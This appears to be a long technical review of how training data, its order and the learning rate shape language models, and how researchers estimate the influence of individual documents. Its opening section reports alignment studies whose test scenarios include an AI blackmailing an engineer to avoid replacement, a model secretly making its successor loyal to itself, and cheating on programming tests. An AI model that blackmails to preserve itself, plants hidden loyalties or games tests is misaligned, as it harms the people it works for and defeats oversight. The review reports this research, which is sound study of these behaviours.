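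For one model, researchers used lists of words and phrases to remove documents about AI, along with hostile depictions of other non-human minds. This removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, which they replaced with repeats of other documents. For two more models, they kept the ordinary text and added machine-written news articles, research papers, stories and textbook chapters. In one set of documents, an AI facing a difficult choice behaves as its developers would want, and in the other it doesn't. Each set supplied about 1% of the tokens.

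The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or secretly to its own. For 2,671 of the questions, Tice and colleagues had generated matching training documents, on average about 2,800 on each side. They wrote none for the other 1,503, which came from textbooks. The models chose the misaligned action, the one contrary to the developers' intentions, at these rates before post-training:

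| Text about AI in training | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The improvement in the last row carried over to questions for which the model had trained on no matching documents, so the model wasn't just recalling answers. Adding text also had well over twice the effect of filtering, though the amount added was only about a ninth of the amount the filter removed.

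The evidence that negative text does harm is weaker. Tice and colleagues presented the answers in both orders, so a model that picked at random would choose the misaligned action 50% of the time. The rise from 45% to 51% is therefore a move to chance level, and the rate did not rise on the other questions. The result for filtering is stronger, but the filter also removed a lot of text unrelated to misbehaving machines. They trained each variant only once, because a run took about 20,000 hours of processing time on high-end processors.

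Equal amounts of positive and negative text didn't have equal and opposite effects. One possible reason is that ordinary web text already contains many stories of dangerous AI, so another 1% adds little. A second is that the positive documents often describe the AI considering the bad option and rejecting it, so they teach the model about both options, whereas filtering leaves it with little information about either.

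### What survives post-training

Tice and colleagues put every model through the same post-training, which included about 150,000 safety examples. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model given extra positive text chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model given ordinary text. The model given extra negative text throughout training also did better than the ordinary one, so although this text had slightly worsened the base model, it apparently made post-training more effective.

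Adding the documents only in midtraining, or only in a final stretch of 1 billion tokens, used about 500 million tokens of new text, a tenth as much as adding them throughout. For the positive documents, the rates after post-training were 13.2% when they were present throughout and 15.2% when they came only at the end. The rate was therefore two percentage points lower with ten times as much text, although the two versions also differ in timing.

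OpenAI tried the same documents on a larger commercial-style model. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes training a model the size of its o4-mini on 340 million tokens of either the positive or the negative documents. It then trained the model to reason about mathematics, code and similar problems, without any safety training. On Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, the models came out in the expected order, with smaller differences. On more realistic tests the direction of the documents mostly stopped mattering:

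- In seven tests based on chat, the models trained on positive and negative documents scored about the same in five. Both did at least as well as a model given neither.
- In tests where the model acted on its own, such as programming tasks that it could only pass by cheating, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make misbehaviour more prominent for the model, and that this helps it learn good conduct later. If so, the number of documents about AI misconduct in a corpus could matter far more than the moral they draw.

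Anthropic reports a more lasting effect from different documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on text about the constitution that sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, together with stories about admirable AIs that didn't involve blackmail. In a test where an AI can avoid replacement by blackmailing an engineer, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. Models given more tokens generally did better, but the smaller sets differed somewhat in content from the larger ones, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the amount of text. The benefit persisted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmless behaviour.

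OpenAI's later training had no such aim, which may explain some of the difference. The documents differed too. In separate fine-tuning experiments, Kutasov and colleagues found that the kind of text mattered far more than the amount. About 30 million tokens of conversations in which the assistant declined to misbehave reduced misconduct from 22% to 15%. Similar conversations in which the assistant also explained its values reduced misconduct to about 3%. Training on 3 million tokens of thoughtful advice to people facing ethical dilemmas worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of conversations modelled closely on the test.

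A test run right after training can also miss an effect. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026), the amount of text about music in pretraining made almost no difference to how well models predicted such text right after fine-tuning on it. But after further fine-tuning on chemistry, the models pretrained on more text about music retained more of that ability.

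The amount of misaligned text in pretraining may affect how readily misconduct spreads, depending on the task. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the share of misaligned examples in a synthetic pretraining set from 32.5% to 100%, then fine-tuned the models to misbehave in one narrow area. On the easiest task, the misconduct spread to other areas at a rate of 15% to 18% regardless of the share. On the hardest task, the rate roughly doubled as the share rose, from about 7% to 15%.

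### Attitudes and motives

These experiments show that text about AI can change a model's attitudes, meaning what it endorses and which option it picks in a described dilemma. It is harder to show that a model has a motive, which would have to explain what the model does across many situations, including ones where acting on the motive has drawbacks. A model that picks the self-serving answer might have a self-serving motive, or it might be predicting what an AI in this kind of story usually does. Tice and colleagues describe their test as a measure of how the model expects an AI assistant to behave.

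Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating the two in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign ships' crews to trading runs, and trained models on documents describing either clerks who follow a charter of fair rules or clerks who choose the cheapest crew. They next fine-tuned the models on 8,192 assignments in which both motives led to the same choice. They then tested the models on cases where the motives conflicted.

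The models' choices depended on the documents they had trained on. A 110-billion-parameter model trained on 190 million tokens about the charter followed it 90% of the time, while one trained on documents about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The first model kept to the charter even as the price of doing so rose, as one would expect of a real preference.

However, Baines and colleagues undid this by replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with ones in which the clerk chose profit over the charter. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time. The replacements contained fewer than 100,000 tokens, yet they outweighed 190 million. In models of several sizes, changing the mix of fine-tuning examples altered behaviour more than even large changes in the number of documents did. A plausible reason is that the examples showed directly what to do in a conflict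 and came last in training.

When asked about the charter in conversation, the altered model still gave correct answers about its rules and expressed a preference for them over profit about as often as before. An interview would therefore have shown the effect of the 190 million tokens but not that of the 164 examples controlling the model's choices.

Baines and colleagues used an artificial setting and ran most versions only once. In a related experiment, they replaced the fine-tuning examples with reinforcement learning and let a model reason before it answered. The model often used the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting phrases it could only have learned from the documents, but then chose the cheapest crew anyway. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the charter's rules or was ignoring them.

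## Training order, learning rate and end-of-training data

The 164 fine-tuning examples that outweighed 190 million tokens in Baines and colleagues' experiment had the advantage of coming last. Later training steps can alter the effects of earlier text, and almost no steps follow the last text in a run. But developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, so the last text also gets the smallest steps. Which effect matters more depends on the learning-rate schedule, and in at least one well-known model the final documents can hardly have had any effect.

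### The weight of a training step

At each step AdamW, the usual training rule, shrinks all the parameters slightly through weight decay and adds a new update:

θₜ = (1 − ηₜλ) θₜ₋₁ − ηₜuₜ

Here λ is the strength of the weight decay, and uₜ is the gradient after smoothing over recent steps and rescaling for each parameter. The parameters already contain all the earlier updates, so each step shrinks those too. The update from step i enters with a factor of ηᵢ, and every later step j multiplies it by (1 − ηⱼλ). After the last step, T, the parameters are therefore a weighted sum of the terms −uᵢ/λ, with weights

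cᵢ = ηᵢλ × ∏ (1 − ηⱼλ), with the product running from j = i + 1 to T

These weights, plus a remainder for the random starting parameters, add up to 1, so the finished model is a weighted average over its training steps. A higher learning rate at step i raises cᵢ, and higher learning rates at later steps lower it.

Suppose the learning rate falls in a straight line from its peak η to zero, with no warmup, and that η × λ × T = 10. At a fraction s of the way through the run, the rate is (1 − s) times its peak. The product of many factors slightly below 1 is close to an exponential, which gives

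c(s) ≈ (10/T) × (1 − s) × e^(−5(1 − s)²)

This weight is largest when (1 − s)² = 1/10, or about 68% of the way through the run. It is roughly 19 times the weight at 99%, where the steps are tiny, and 12 times the weight at 10%, where later steps have shrunk most of the original weight. The last tenth of the run holds 5% of the total weight, compared with 19% for the tenth between 60% and 70%.

Stronger weight decay or a longer run moves the peak later. Without weight decay, earlier updates don't shrink, so each document's weight follows the learning rate at its training step, as in the crude sum of gradient steps described earlier. With weight decay and a constant learning rate, the last documents have the most weight. If ηλT is still 10, the last tenth of the run holds 63% of the total weight.

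### Why the weight is not yet influence

The value of cᵢ describes how much of an update remains in the final parameters, but not whether the update still helps. The gradient depends on the parameters at step i, so a change that improved the predictions then may do little after the other parameters have changed.

In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025) tested finished models on their own training batches, in the original order, to see how much they retained from each part of training. The batches were drawn at random from one source, so early and late batches were equally difficult on average, and a model that retained them equally well would have the same average loss on both. Instead, the loss was lower on batches from some parts of the run. The researchers call a plot of these losses a training re-evaluation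 curve and produced 578 of them for models with 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters.

The curves confirmed that cᵢ is only part of the explanation. When the learning rate rose and fell in cycles, c peaked in each cycle, but the loss dipped much less at the early peaks than at the late ones. In another test, two 3.9-billion-parameter models had different curves despite identical weights c. They trained on the same data with the same settings, but one started from random parameters and the other from a checkpoint that had already trained on about 900 billion tokens.

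Bergsma and colleagues therefore add a term for the point in training:

predicted loss = 1 − c(s)^p × s^m

The loss is scaled so that 1 means the model does no better on a batch than on unseen text. The paper sets p to 0.5. The factor s^m is close to zero early in training and reaches 1 at the end, and a larger m reduces the effect of early steps more. The paper fits a rule for m to its smallest models, using tokens per parameter and ηλT. The formula predicts the shape of a curve but not its depth, and its predicted curves for a model 30 times as large had a correlation of almost 0.99 with the measured ones.

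For the linear schedule above, the correction moves the peak a long way. The right-hand column uses m = 8 as an illustration:

| Point in the run | Weight c, relative to its peak | Predicted drop in loss, relative to its peak |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| 30% | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.01 |
| 68% | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| 80% | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 95% | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| 99% | 0.05 | 0.62 |

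### Placing code in each tenth of a run

A low loss on old batches might only mean that the model has memorised them, so Bergsma and colleagues tested whether the low point is also a good place for valuable data. They trained 610-million-parameter models on 50 billion tokens, of which 45 billion were general text and 5 billion came from a blend with a lot of code. They placed the code blend in a different tenth of the run for each of ten models, and measured how well each model predicted new text from that blend. They did this with three learning-rate schedules, for 30 models in all.

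For every schedule, the best place for the code was the tenth of training with the lowest re-evaluation loss. This was the last tenth when the learning rate fell steadily to zero. With these settings, ηλT was about 10, as in the worked example, so using c alone to place the code would have put it around 70% of the way through training and given a worse result.

Another schedule kept the rate high for 70% of the run and then cut it to a hundredth of that value. The last 30% of such a run holds only about 3% of the total weight. The code helped most when it came before the cut, even though the ordinary training loss fell quickly afterward. Saving the best data for the end because of that fall would have been a mistake.

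All 30 models predicted code better than a model trained on none of it, but mixing the code evenly through the run worked better than every placement except the best one. Because the code displaced general text wherever it went, the same models also test the effect of leaving out general text at different points. Predictions of general text suffered most when the missing text came from the low point of the curve, so any text there, good or bad, seems to count more.

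The curves are less useful for comparing learning-rate schedules. When the learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak, code in the last tenth of training worked better than code in many positions did when the rate fell to zero, although its re-evaluation loss was higher. Bergsma and colleagues suggest that a model can reach a low loss on old text either by memorising it or by learning something more general. The dips also became shallower with more training tokens per parameter, so position may matter less in a heavily trained model such as Olmo 3 than in these small models.

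### Three steps at the end of Llama 3

For Llama 3, Meta tried annealing, a late training stage like midtraining, on the training questions for GSM8K, a school mathematics test. The 8-billion-parameter model improved substantially on the test, but the 405-billion-parameter model did not.

Bergsma and colleagues point out that the larger model hardly trained on the questions. Its annealing phase covered 40 million tokens in batches of 16 million, so it lasted about three steps, while the learning rate fell from 8 × 10⁻⁷ to zero. With a weight decay of 0.1, a common value, those steps together would have about one ten-millionth of the total weight. A list of the training data would correctly include the questions, even though they had almost no effect on the model.

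This is a convincing explanation for the lack of effect, but it comes from a calculation, and nobody has tested it by retraining the model with the questions placed earlier. A model that size may also have had less to gain because it could already solve most of the problems.

The same method suggests that OLMo 2's developers placed their best data well. They trained the 13-billion-parameter model on it for the last 5.7% of training, which matches the predicted dip. Other researchers, working with an 8-billion-parameter model, got the best results by introducing the better data with 40% of training left, and the predicted dip for that model was much wider.

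### Midtraining in Olmo 3

Olmo 3's midtraining stage shows how much a developer can change in a small part of a run. The figures that Ettinger and colleagues give for individual sources in its 100-billion-token mix add up to these totals:

| Material | Tokens (billions) | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 27.4 | Highly rated pages, and pages on science and technology |
| Code | 20.0 | GitHub files, and Python code rewritten by a model |
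| Mathematics | 19.2 | Machine-written problems and solutions, and rewritten web pages |
| Questions and answers | 13.9 | Quizzes made from Reddit discussions, Wikipedia passages and web pages |
| Worked reasoning | 8.3 | Long step-by-step solutions from other models |
| Instructions | 6.1 | Example tasks and responses |
| Scientific PDFs | 5.0 | Highly rated documents |

More than half of this data is synthetic, mostly text that other models wrote or rewrote. Ai2 kept some web pages and PDFs so that the mix would not differ too sharply from the pretraining data.

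The chance that a document was included depended heavily on its source. Midtraining used almost all of TinyMATH, a set of new problems modelled on the MATH test of competition mathematics, but fewer than 2% of the 965 million highly rated web pages available.

#### Small trial runs

Ai2 tested candidate datasets in short runs that it calls microanneals. In the standard version, it mixed 5 billion tokens from one dataset with 5 billion tokens of web text and continued training a model on the mixture while lowering the learning rate. It compared the result with that of a second run on 10 billion tokens of web text. For mathematics alone, Ettinger and colleagues considered 25 sources in 80 microanneals and kept five of the sources.

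Some small datasets had large effects. The 1.14 billion tokens of TinyMATH raised scores by 13.2 points on MATH and 13.9 on GSM8K. CraneMath, the set of rewritten mathematical pages, raised the same scores by 18.5 and 27.4 points. The quizzes made from Reddit discussions added about 3 points on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

These gains are not directly comparable. The Reddit figure is the improvement over the run on web text, while the mathematics figures are improvements over the model before the trial. The mathematics figures therefore include whatever the web text and falling learning rate contributed.

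A dataset also gets far more weight in a trial than in the final mix. CraneMath would make up half the tokens of a standard trial, but it was 5.6% of the midtraining mix. The number of tokens can affect the result too. Training on 5 billion tokens of CraneCode, the rewritten Python, raised the score on a programming test by 5 points, and training on 12.5 billion raised it by 13.5. Ai2 therefore also ran five rounds of tests with complete 100-billion-token mixes, and fine-tuned the resulting models to check that the gains lasted.

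#### How much more a midtraining document counts

Ettinger and colleagues saved small, valuable sources for midtraining because they expected these sources to have little effect in pretraining. A single pass over a source contains the same number of tokens in either stage, but the source's position in training and how densely it appears are different. Gu and colleagues' work on frequency thresholds suggests that density can matter for learning facts.

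The formula for cᵢ gives a rough estimate of the effect of the change of position. *KletterMix* (2026), a study of German training data that starts from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, identifies the model's pretraining checkpoint as step 1,413,814. Pretraining covered 5.93 trillion tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens per step. With batches of the same size, midtraining would take about 23,800 steps.

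A plausible learning rate comes from another model. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes midtraining on the same Ai2 mix with a peak rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and a linear decay. If the rate falls to zero, it averages 10⁻⁴. With a weight decay of 0.1, the sum of ηλ over the stage is then 0.24, and midtraining's share of the total weight is

1 − e^(−0.24) ≈ 21%

Midtraining has less than 2% of the tokens. On these assumptions, one exposure in midtraining has about 16 times the weight of an average exposure in pretraining, which is more than the combined weight of the seven copies that the best web pages could get in the pretraining mix.

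The result is sensitive to the learning rate and batch size. If midtraining began at 3 × 10⁻⁵, a tenth of the smaller model's pretraining peak, its share would be 3.5% and the ratio about 2. Halving the batch size at the higher rate would more than double the ratio, because each document would make up a larger part of its step. Estimating a document's weight in midtraining therefore requires both settings as well as the list of data sources.

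Some developers also average the parameters of several midtraining runs. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* describes averaging four checkpoints for the larger OLMo 2 models, three trained on a 100-billion-token sample and one on a 300-billion-token sample. A document found only in the larger sample affects only one of the four checkpoints, so averaging cuts its weight to a quarter. Instella-MoE's developers averaged three runs on slightly different data, one with more reasoning material than the others. Text found only in that run kept a third of its weight.

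### Should the best data come last?

Developers commonly put the best data at the end of training, and this works in many models, but a falling learning rate may waste that data. In *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens of web text, in random order or sorted from lowest to highest quality score. With a constant learning rate, models trained on the sorted data predicted high-quality text clearly better than those trained in random order. This advantage shrank as the decay became longer or deeper, and almost vanished when the rate fell close to zero.

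Developers lower the rate for a good reason, though. Each batch is a small sample, so its gradient is partly noise, and smaller steps reduce the effect of that noise on the finished model. Luo and colleagues looked for other ways to get this benefit. They found that sorted data worked best if the rate fell only to about a third of its peak. They also tried keeping the rate constant and averaging the last six checkpoints, which cancels some noise without shrinking the steps:

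| Order of the data | Learning rate | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Constant, then decay to near zero | 50.56 |
| Sorted | Constant, then decay to near zero | 50.34 |
| Random | Constant, with averaging | 49.94 |
| Sorted | Constant, with averaging | 50.95 |

The differences are small, and a few tenths of a point could easily be chance. They are larger in a test that imitated midtraining by using ordinary web text first and better text afterward. Sorting all the data and averaging the checkpoints scored 48.69, compared with 47.49 for random order within each stage and the usual learning rate decay.

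*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar interaction. The model's developers raised the share of curated data in the last 10% of training. This gave the best of four results when the learning rate had stayed high until then, but made the score slightly worse with a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate gradually throughout the run. The developers suspect that the model needed time to adapt to the new material and that the rate was already too low.

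#### Changing the data and the learning rate together

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) contains the largest set of controlled comparisons, with more than 250 runs. In the main experiments, a 630-million-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens of web text, then on 21 billion more tokens in a second stage that included a fixed share of mathematical web pages. The mathematics could come in one pure block at the end, or start earlier and share batches with web text. For example, if mathematics made up 10% of the second stage, it could fill the last tenth of that stage or half of each batch for the last fifth.

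Starting earlier with a mixture gave better predictions of mathematical text when the learning rate fell throughout the stage, but the pure block at the end was best when the learning rate was constant. The documents and exposure counts were the same in both cases, so the difference in learning rate reversed the ranking.

Models predicted mathematics best when the learning rate stayed high as the mathematics began and fell only near the end. For a fixed mixture, the best decay took up the last 40% of the period with mathematics, which worked better than starting the decay when the mathematics began or not decaying at all. This pattern held in all 19 sets of runs that varied the length of the decay, though the best length was shorter in a second type of model. Better predictions of mathematics usually came with worse predictions of web text, so the best schedule for mathematics may not be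 the best for the model as a whole.

A simplified mathematical model in the same work explains the reversal. In it, learning the material that occurs only in the special data depends on the sum of the learning rates at the steps where that data appears. With a constant rate, a fixed number of tokens gives the same sum wherever they are placed, and late placement works better because it leaves more special training to correct earlier noise. With a falling rate, moving some of the data earlier increases the sum, and at some point this gain outweighs the better noise correction from late placement.

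#### A theory of data quality

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?*, reach a more nuanced conclusion by treating quality as a lack of noise. In their theory, all documents teach the same thing, but poor ones do so with more random error. For a run of length T with a constant learning rate, the remaining error is roughly

T^(−a) + η ∫ K(T − t) × σ²(t)/b(t) dt

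The first term is what the model has not yet had time to learn, and a describes how quickly it learns. The second term is noise left over from training. σ² is the noise in the data at time t, and b is the batch size at that time. Larger batches average out more noise. K is largest for recent steps because later training has had little time to correct them.

If the batch size never changes, it is best to put all the clean data at the end of training, where leftover noise does the most harm. This supports the custom of saving clean data for the end, but few developers use that schedule. If the batch size grows during training in the way that best controls noise, the larger batches already limit noise in the final steps, so the position of the clean data doesn't affect the result.

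Zhu and colleagues next let the data and batch size vary together and find two cases. When noise is the main obstacle, the clean data can go anywhere in training, as long as the batches become smaller when it arrives. The model then takes more steps on the same tokens without adding noise. When slow learning is the main obstacle, the clean data should come last, with small batches for most of the run and larger ones at the very end.

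They turned this into a recipe for midtraining that cuts the batch size when the better data begins, holds it there, and then raises it. They tested it on a model with 15 billion parameters, of which 2.4 billion are active for any one token, using 108 billion tokens of midtraining data:

| Schedule | Average score | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine decay | 48.48 | 62.97 |
| Constant rate, then decay | 49.76 | 65.59 |
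| Small batches, then larger ones | 51.46 | 69.82 |

In a separate comparison, a constant batch of half the usual size did worse than cutting the batch size and then raising it, even though the constant batch took more steps, so the number of steps alone doesn't explain the gain. In tests on public data, the recipe also improved the average score over the best alternative by 3.3 points for a 600-million-parameter model and 5.3 points for a larger one. It took 10% to 20% longer to run, so its advantage is smaller per hour of computing.

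#### Where the studies agree

The theory of quality and the re-evaluation curves concern different kinds of good data. A cleaner explanation of something already in the corpus fits the theory well. Adding code to a corpus that has almost none is closer to what Bergsma and colleagues tested, and it requires the model to learn and retain something new. The theory also assumes a simple linear model whose loss keeps the same shape throughout training, so it doesn't include the drift they measured.

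Even so, the experiments consistently support placing scarce data late in training, while the learning rate is still high, but not in the last steps before it reaches zero. *Straight to Zero* (2025) found the same pattern by comparing how closely models fitted different parts of their training data. Models trained with a constant rate, or one that fell only to a tenth of its peak, fitted the end of their data especially closely. When the rate decayed to zero, models fitted batches slightly before the end most closely.

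The timing of data can matter after pretraining as well. Bergsma and colleagues took a finished 3.9-billion-parameter model, raised its learning rate again and trained it on another 18 billion tokens, including 1.3 billion rich in mathematics. Putting the mathematics halfway through this extra training worked better than putting it at the end at all three learning rates they tried. At the highest rate, however, the model was worse at mathematics than before the extra training.

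A developer also has to decide whether to judge a learning rate schedule before or after fine-tuning. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) found in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* that models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters did better after fine-tuning if the learning rate had stayed constant throughout pretraining. The schedule that gives the best pretrained model may therefore not give the best assistant.

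### Forgetting early text

The placement experiments measure how well a model predicts a type of text, not whether it remembers a particular passage. The Hubble models provide the best evidence on memorization. Wei and colleagues trained six versions with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each and inserted the same kinds of test passages at different times. Two versions received the passages only in the first or second half of training, and the other four only in a single quarter.

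When the passages appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished model showed no sign of having memorised them. Checkpoints from partway through training showed that it had memorised them and later forgot them. When the passages appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorised more than a model trained on them throughout the run.

Part of that last difference may come from spacing. A passage with 256 copies appeared about once every 400 million tokens when spread over the whole run, but about once every 100 million when confined to a quarter. The first and last quarters had the same spacing, so comparing them gives a cleaner measure of the effect of position. One would also expect the difference between them from the step weights, because in the worked example of a linear decay, the first quarter of the run holds 5% of the total weight and the last quarter holds 27%.

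The number of copies needed for memorization depends on how memorization is measured. In an 8-billion-parameter Hubble model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage were enough to make the passage measurably more predictable to the model, but the model began to reproduce such passages word for word only at about 16 copies. With 16 copies of an invented biography, the model could pick out a missing detail almost every time when given the rest of the text, but did much worse when given only the person's name. For some of the standard tests that Wei and colleagues inserted, one copy of a question was enough to raise scores on that question.

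These results support Ai2's decision to concentrate on removing test questions from the late stages of Olmo 3's training. Wei and colleagues similarly recommend that developers put sensitive private information early in training if they have to use it. They describe their tests as a lower bound on what a model has memorised, so early placement may protect this information less than the tests suggest. It would also fail if the same information appeared again later in another document.

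The evidence is mixed. According to Bergsma and colleagues, Stella Biderman and colleagues found in 2023 that order had little effect on which sequences the Pythia models memorised. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, however, found that memorisation in Pythia did depend on order and the learning rate. Differences in measurement may explain much of the disagreement. Biderman and colleagues counted sequences that a model could reproduce exactly, while a change in loss can reveal much weaker memorisation. Many of the sequences they counted may also have had copies elsewhere in the corpus, in which case the model would have trained on them again long after the exposure being counted.

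A model can also forget a passage but keep what it learned from it. For example, it may be unable to recite the pages from which it first learned English grammar, but still retain the grammar because later text uses it too. Early text may also affect how well the model retains what it learns later, as in the earlier experiment with text about music. The first quarter of a training run can therefore affect what the finished model does even when almost no passages from it can be recovered.

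## Measuring the influence of training documents directly

Exposure counts, learning rates and step weights indicate how much a document should affect the finished model. Researchers also try to measure the document's actual influence.

### Retraining and its cost

The most direct way to measure a document's influence is to retrain the model without it and compare the two versions, for example by their loss on a particular answer. Faster methods estimate the result of this experiment, so retraining is the usual standard for judging them. Ai2 ran the experiment on a group of documents when it repeated Olmo 3's midtraining without the leaked test questions.

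Doing this for every document in a large corpus is out of the question. Each document needs its own training run, and testing every combination of N documents would take 2ᴺ runs, as the *Bergson Documentation* points out. (Bergson is a software library for estimating influence.)

One extra training run per document wouldn't be enough to measure its influence. Two models trained on the same data differ if they start from different random parameters or get the data in a different order, and that difference can easily hide the effect of a single document. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) tested this on a small network trained on data about concrete. The predicted effects of removing single examples had a correlation of almost 0.9 with the measured effects, but only after averaging over hundreds of runs.

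Developers can retrain small models instead. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that a change in training data usually affected small and large models similarly, even when the small ones were 175 times smaller. Models 370 times smaller were poor predictors of the effect on large ones. Some effects depend on model size, though. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, for example, larger models could learn rarer facts.

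### Adding up gradient similarities

An early method called TracIn needs no retraining. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, proposed watching how the loss on a test text changes each time the model trains on a given document. If a step on document z moves the parameters by −η∇L(z), the loss on a test text z′ falls by approximately

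ηₜ ∇L(z′, θₜ) · ∇L(z, θₜ)

The dot product is large when a step that improves predictions of z also improves predictions of z′. TracIn adds up these terms over all the steps that used z. It resembles the crude sum of gradient steps described earlier, but also weights each step by how much it helps predict z′.

In this ideal form, TracIn reflects both the exposure count and the learning rate. But it requires the parameters from every step, so Pruthi and colleagues use a handful of saved checkpoints instead. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) explains that this shortcut assumes the model trains on every example once between checkpoints. That is reasonable for a run with one checkpoint per epoch. But in a single-pass run with ten checkpoints, a document that appeared once would get ten contributions, and its score wouldn't depend on whether it appeared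 in the first tenth of training or the last.

TracIn treats the training set as fixed and follows the parameters through time, as the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) notes. It credits a document with the improvement that occurs when the model trains on it, even if later steps undo that improvement or would have produced it anyway. Even the ideal version of TracIn therefore doesn't measure how the model would have differed without the document.

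### Influence functions

Influence functions start from the finished model. Suppose one document z gets slightly more weight in the training loss. The best parameters would then shift a little, and so would any measured behaviour f. Per unit of added weight, the change in f is

−∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the effect in directions where the rest of the corpus strongly constrains the parameters. In a corpus of N documents, adding another copy of z corresponds to a weight of 1/N, and removing one corresponds to −1/N.

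Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied this to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The full Hessian of such a model is far too large to store, so they used the EK-FAC approximation, which treats the layers as independent. They scored at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens for most of the model outputs they studied.

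The formula assumes that training has reached a single best set of parameters, which is not true of language models. Grosse and colleagues accept that influence functions match retraining poorly. Their scores instead approximate the effect of training the finished model a little on z while keeping its parameters and its other predictions close to what they were. The researchers tested their estimates against this effect on a model with 810 million parameters, and did not compare them with retraining.

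Their results suggest that few outputs come from a handful of documents. An influence score of 1 would mean that one more copy of a passage multiplies the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and no passage reached 1 for any of the eight answers they plotted. Influence was still uneven, and in the 22-billion-parameter model the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of total positive influence, depending on the question.

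Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) are more pessimistic. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, they found that influence functions performed poorly on most of their tasks. They attribute this to errors in approximating the Hessian, incomplete convergence in fine-tuning, and the definition of influence itself, because a change in parameters need not produce a corresponding change in behaviour.

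The formula's main defect for estimating training weights is that it uses only the final parameters. It contains no learning rates and no record of when a document appeared, so two copies of a page get the same score even if one appeared at the start of training and the other near the end.

### Following the training path

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, ask a more specific question: what would have happened if the model had missed document z at step s and everything else had stayed the same, including the order of the other batches? For plain gradient descent, the loss on a test text z′ would rise by approximately

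ηₛ ∇L(z′, θ_T)ᵀ [∏ (I − ηₖHₖ)] ∇L(z, θₛ), with the product running over the steps k after s

The last factor is the push from the document when the model trained on it. The product in brackets describes how later training changes that push, and the first gradient converts what remains into a change in loss on the test text. The product resembles the shrinking factors in the step weights for AdamW, but here the shrinkage comes from the later data and differs by direction. If each later batch removes a tenth of the remaining push in some direction, 35% is left after 10 steps and 1% after 44.

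To calculate this, Wang and colleagues save a compressed gradient for every document during training, then work backwards from the last step. They count the full effect of each document in the last batch. From the effect of each earlier document, they subtract the values of later documents, in proportion to how similar their gradients are. The result is the document's "data value embedding". An early page about quantum computing has a higher value if fewer similar pages follow it.

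They compared the estimates with retraining on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, using a small network trained for three epochs. They removed an image either from the last epoch only or from all three. For removal from all three, they added up the image's values from each epoch. The estimates correlated strongly with retraining in both cases. Influence functions gave each image the same score in both cases, and their scores barely correlated with retraining in either.

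Wang and colleagues then applied the method to a 410-million-parameter Pythia model trained on 1% of the usual data. Influence was very high for a brief period at the start, dropped, and then rose gradually until the end. The high start is compatible with Bergsma and colleagues' finding that models retain almost nothing specific from their earliest batches, because a first batch can help the model learn to predict text in general without leaving a trace of its own content. Wang and colleagues also divided each batch's influence by its learning rate, so the actual influence of batches in the warmup period, when the rate is low, would be smaller than their curve suggests.

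The formula also treats AdamW as plain gradient descent. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) introduces a correction for AdamW that fixes the largest error caused by mismatched training settings. The remaining error depends mainly on the learning rate and the number of steps.

The MAGIC method differentiates through the whole training run, including the optimiser. It gives every training example a weight, which is 1 in the actual run, and calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the final output. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that one such calculation predicts the effect of removing any subset, because the predictions for the individual examples add up. According to *MAGIC* (2025), these predictions ranked the effects of removing 1% of the data almost perfectly but became less accurate when 20% was removed. The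 *Bergson Documentation* gives MAGIC's compute requirement as three to five training runs, compared with one or two for EK-FAC.

The methods capture the three main factors as follows:

| Method | Exposure count | Order | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn, every step | Yes | Only through the parameters at each step | Yes |
| TracIn, checkpoints | Assumes one exposure per interval | No | At checkpoints only |
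| Influence functions | No, each copy gets the same score | No | No |
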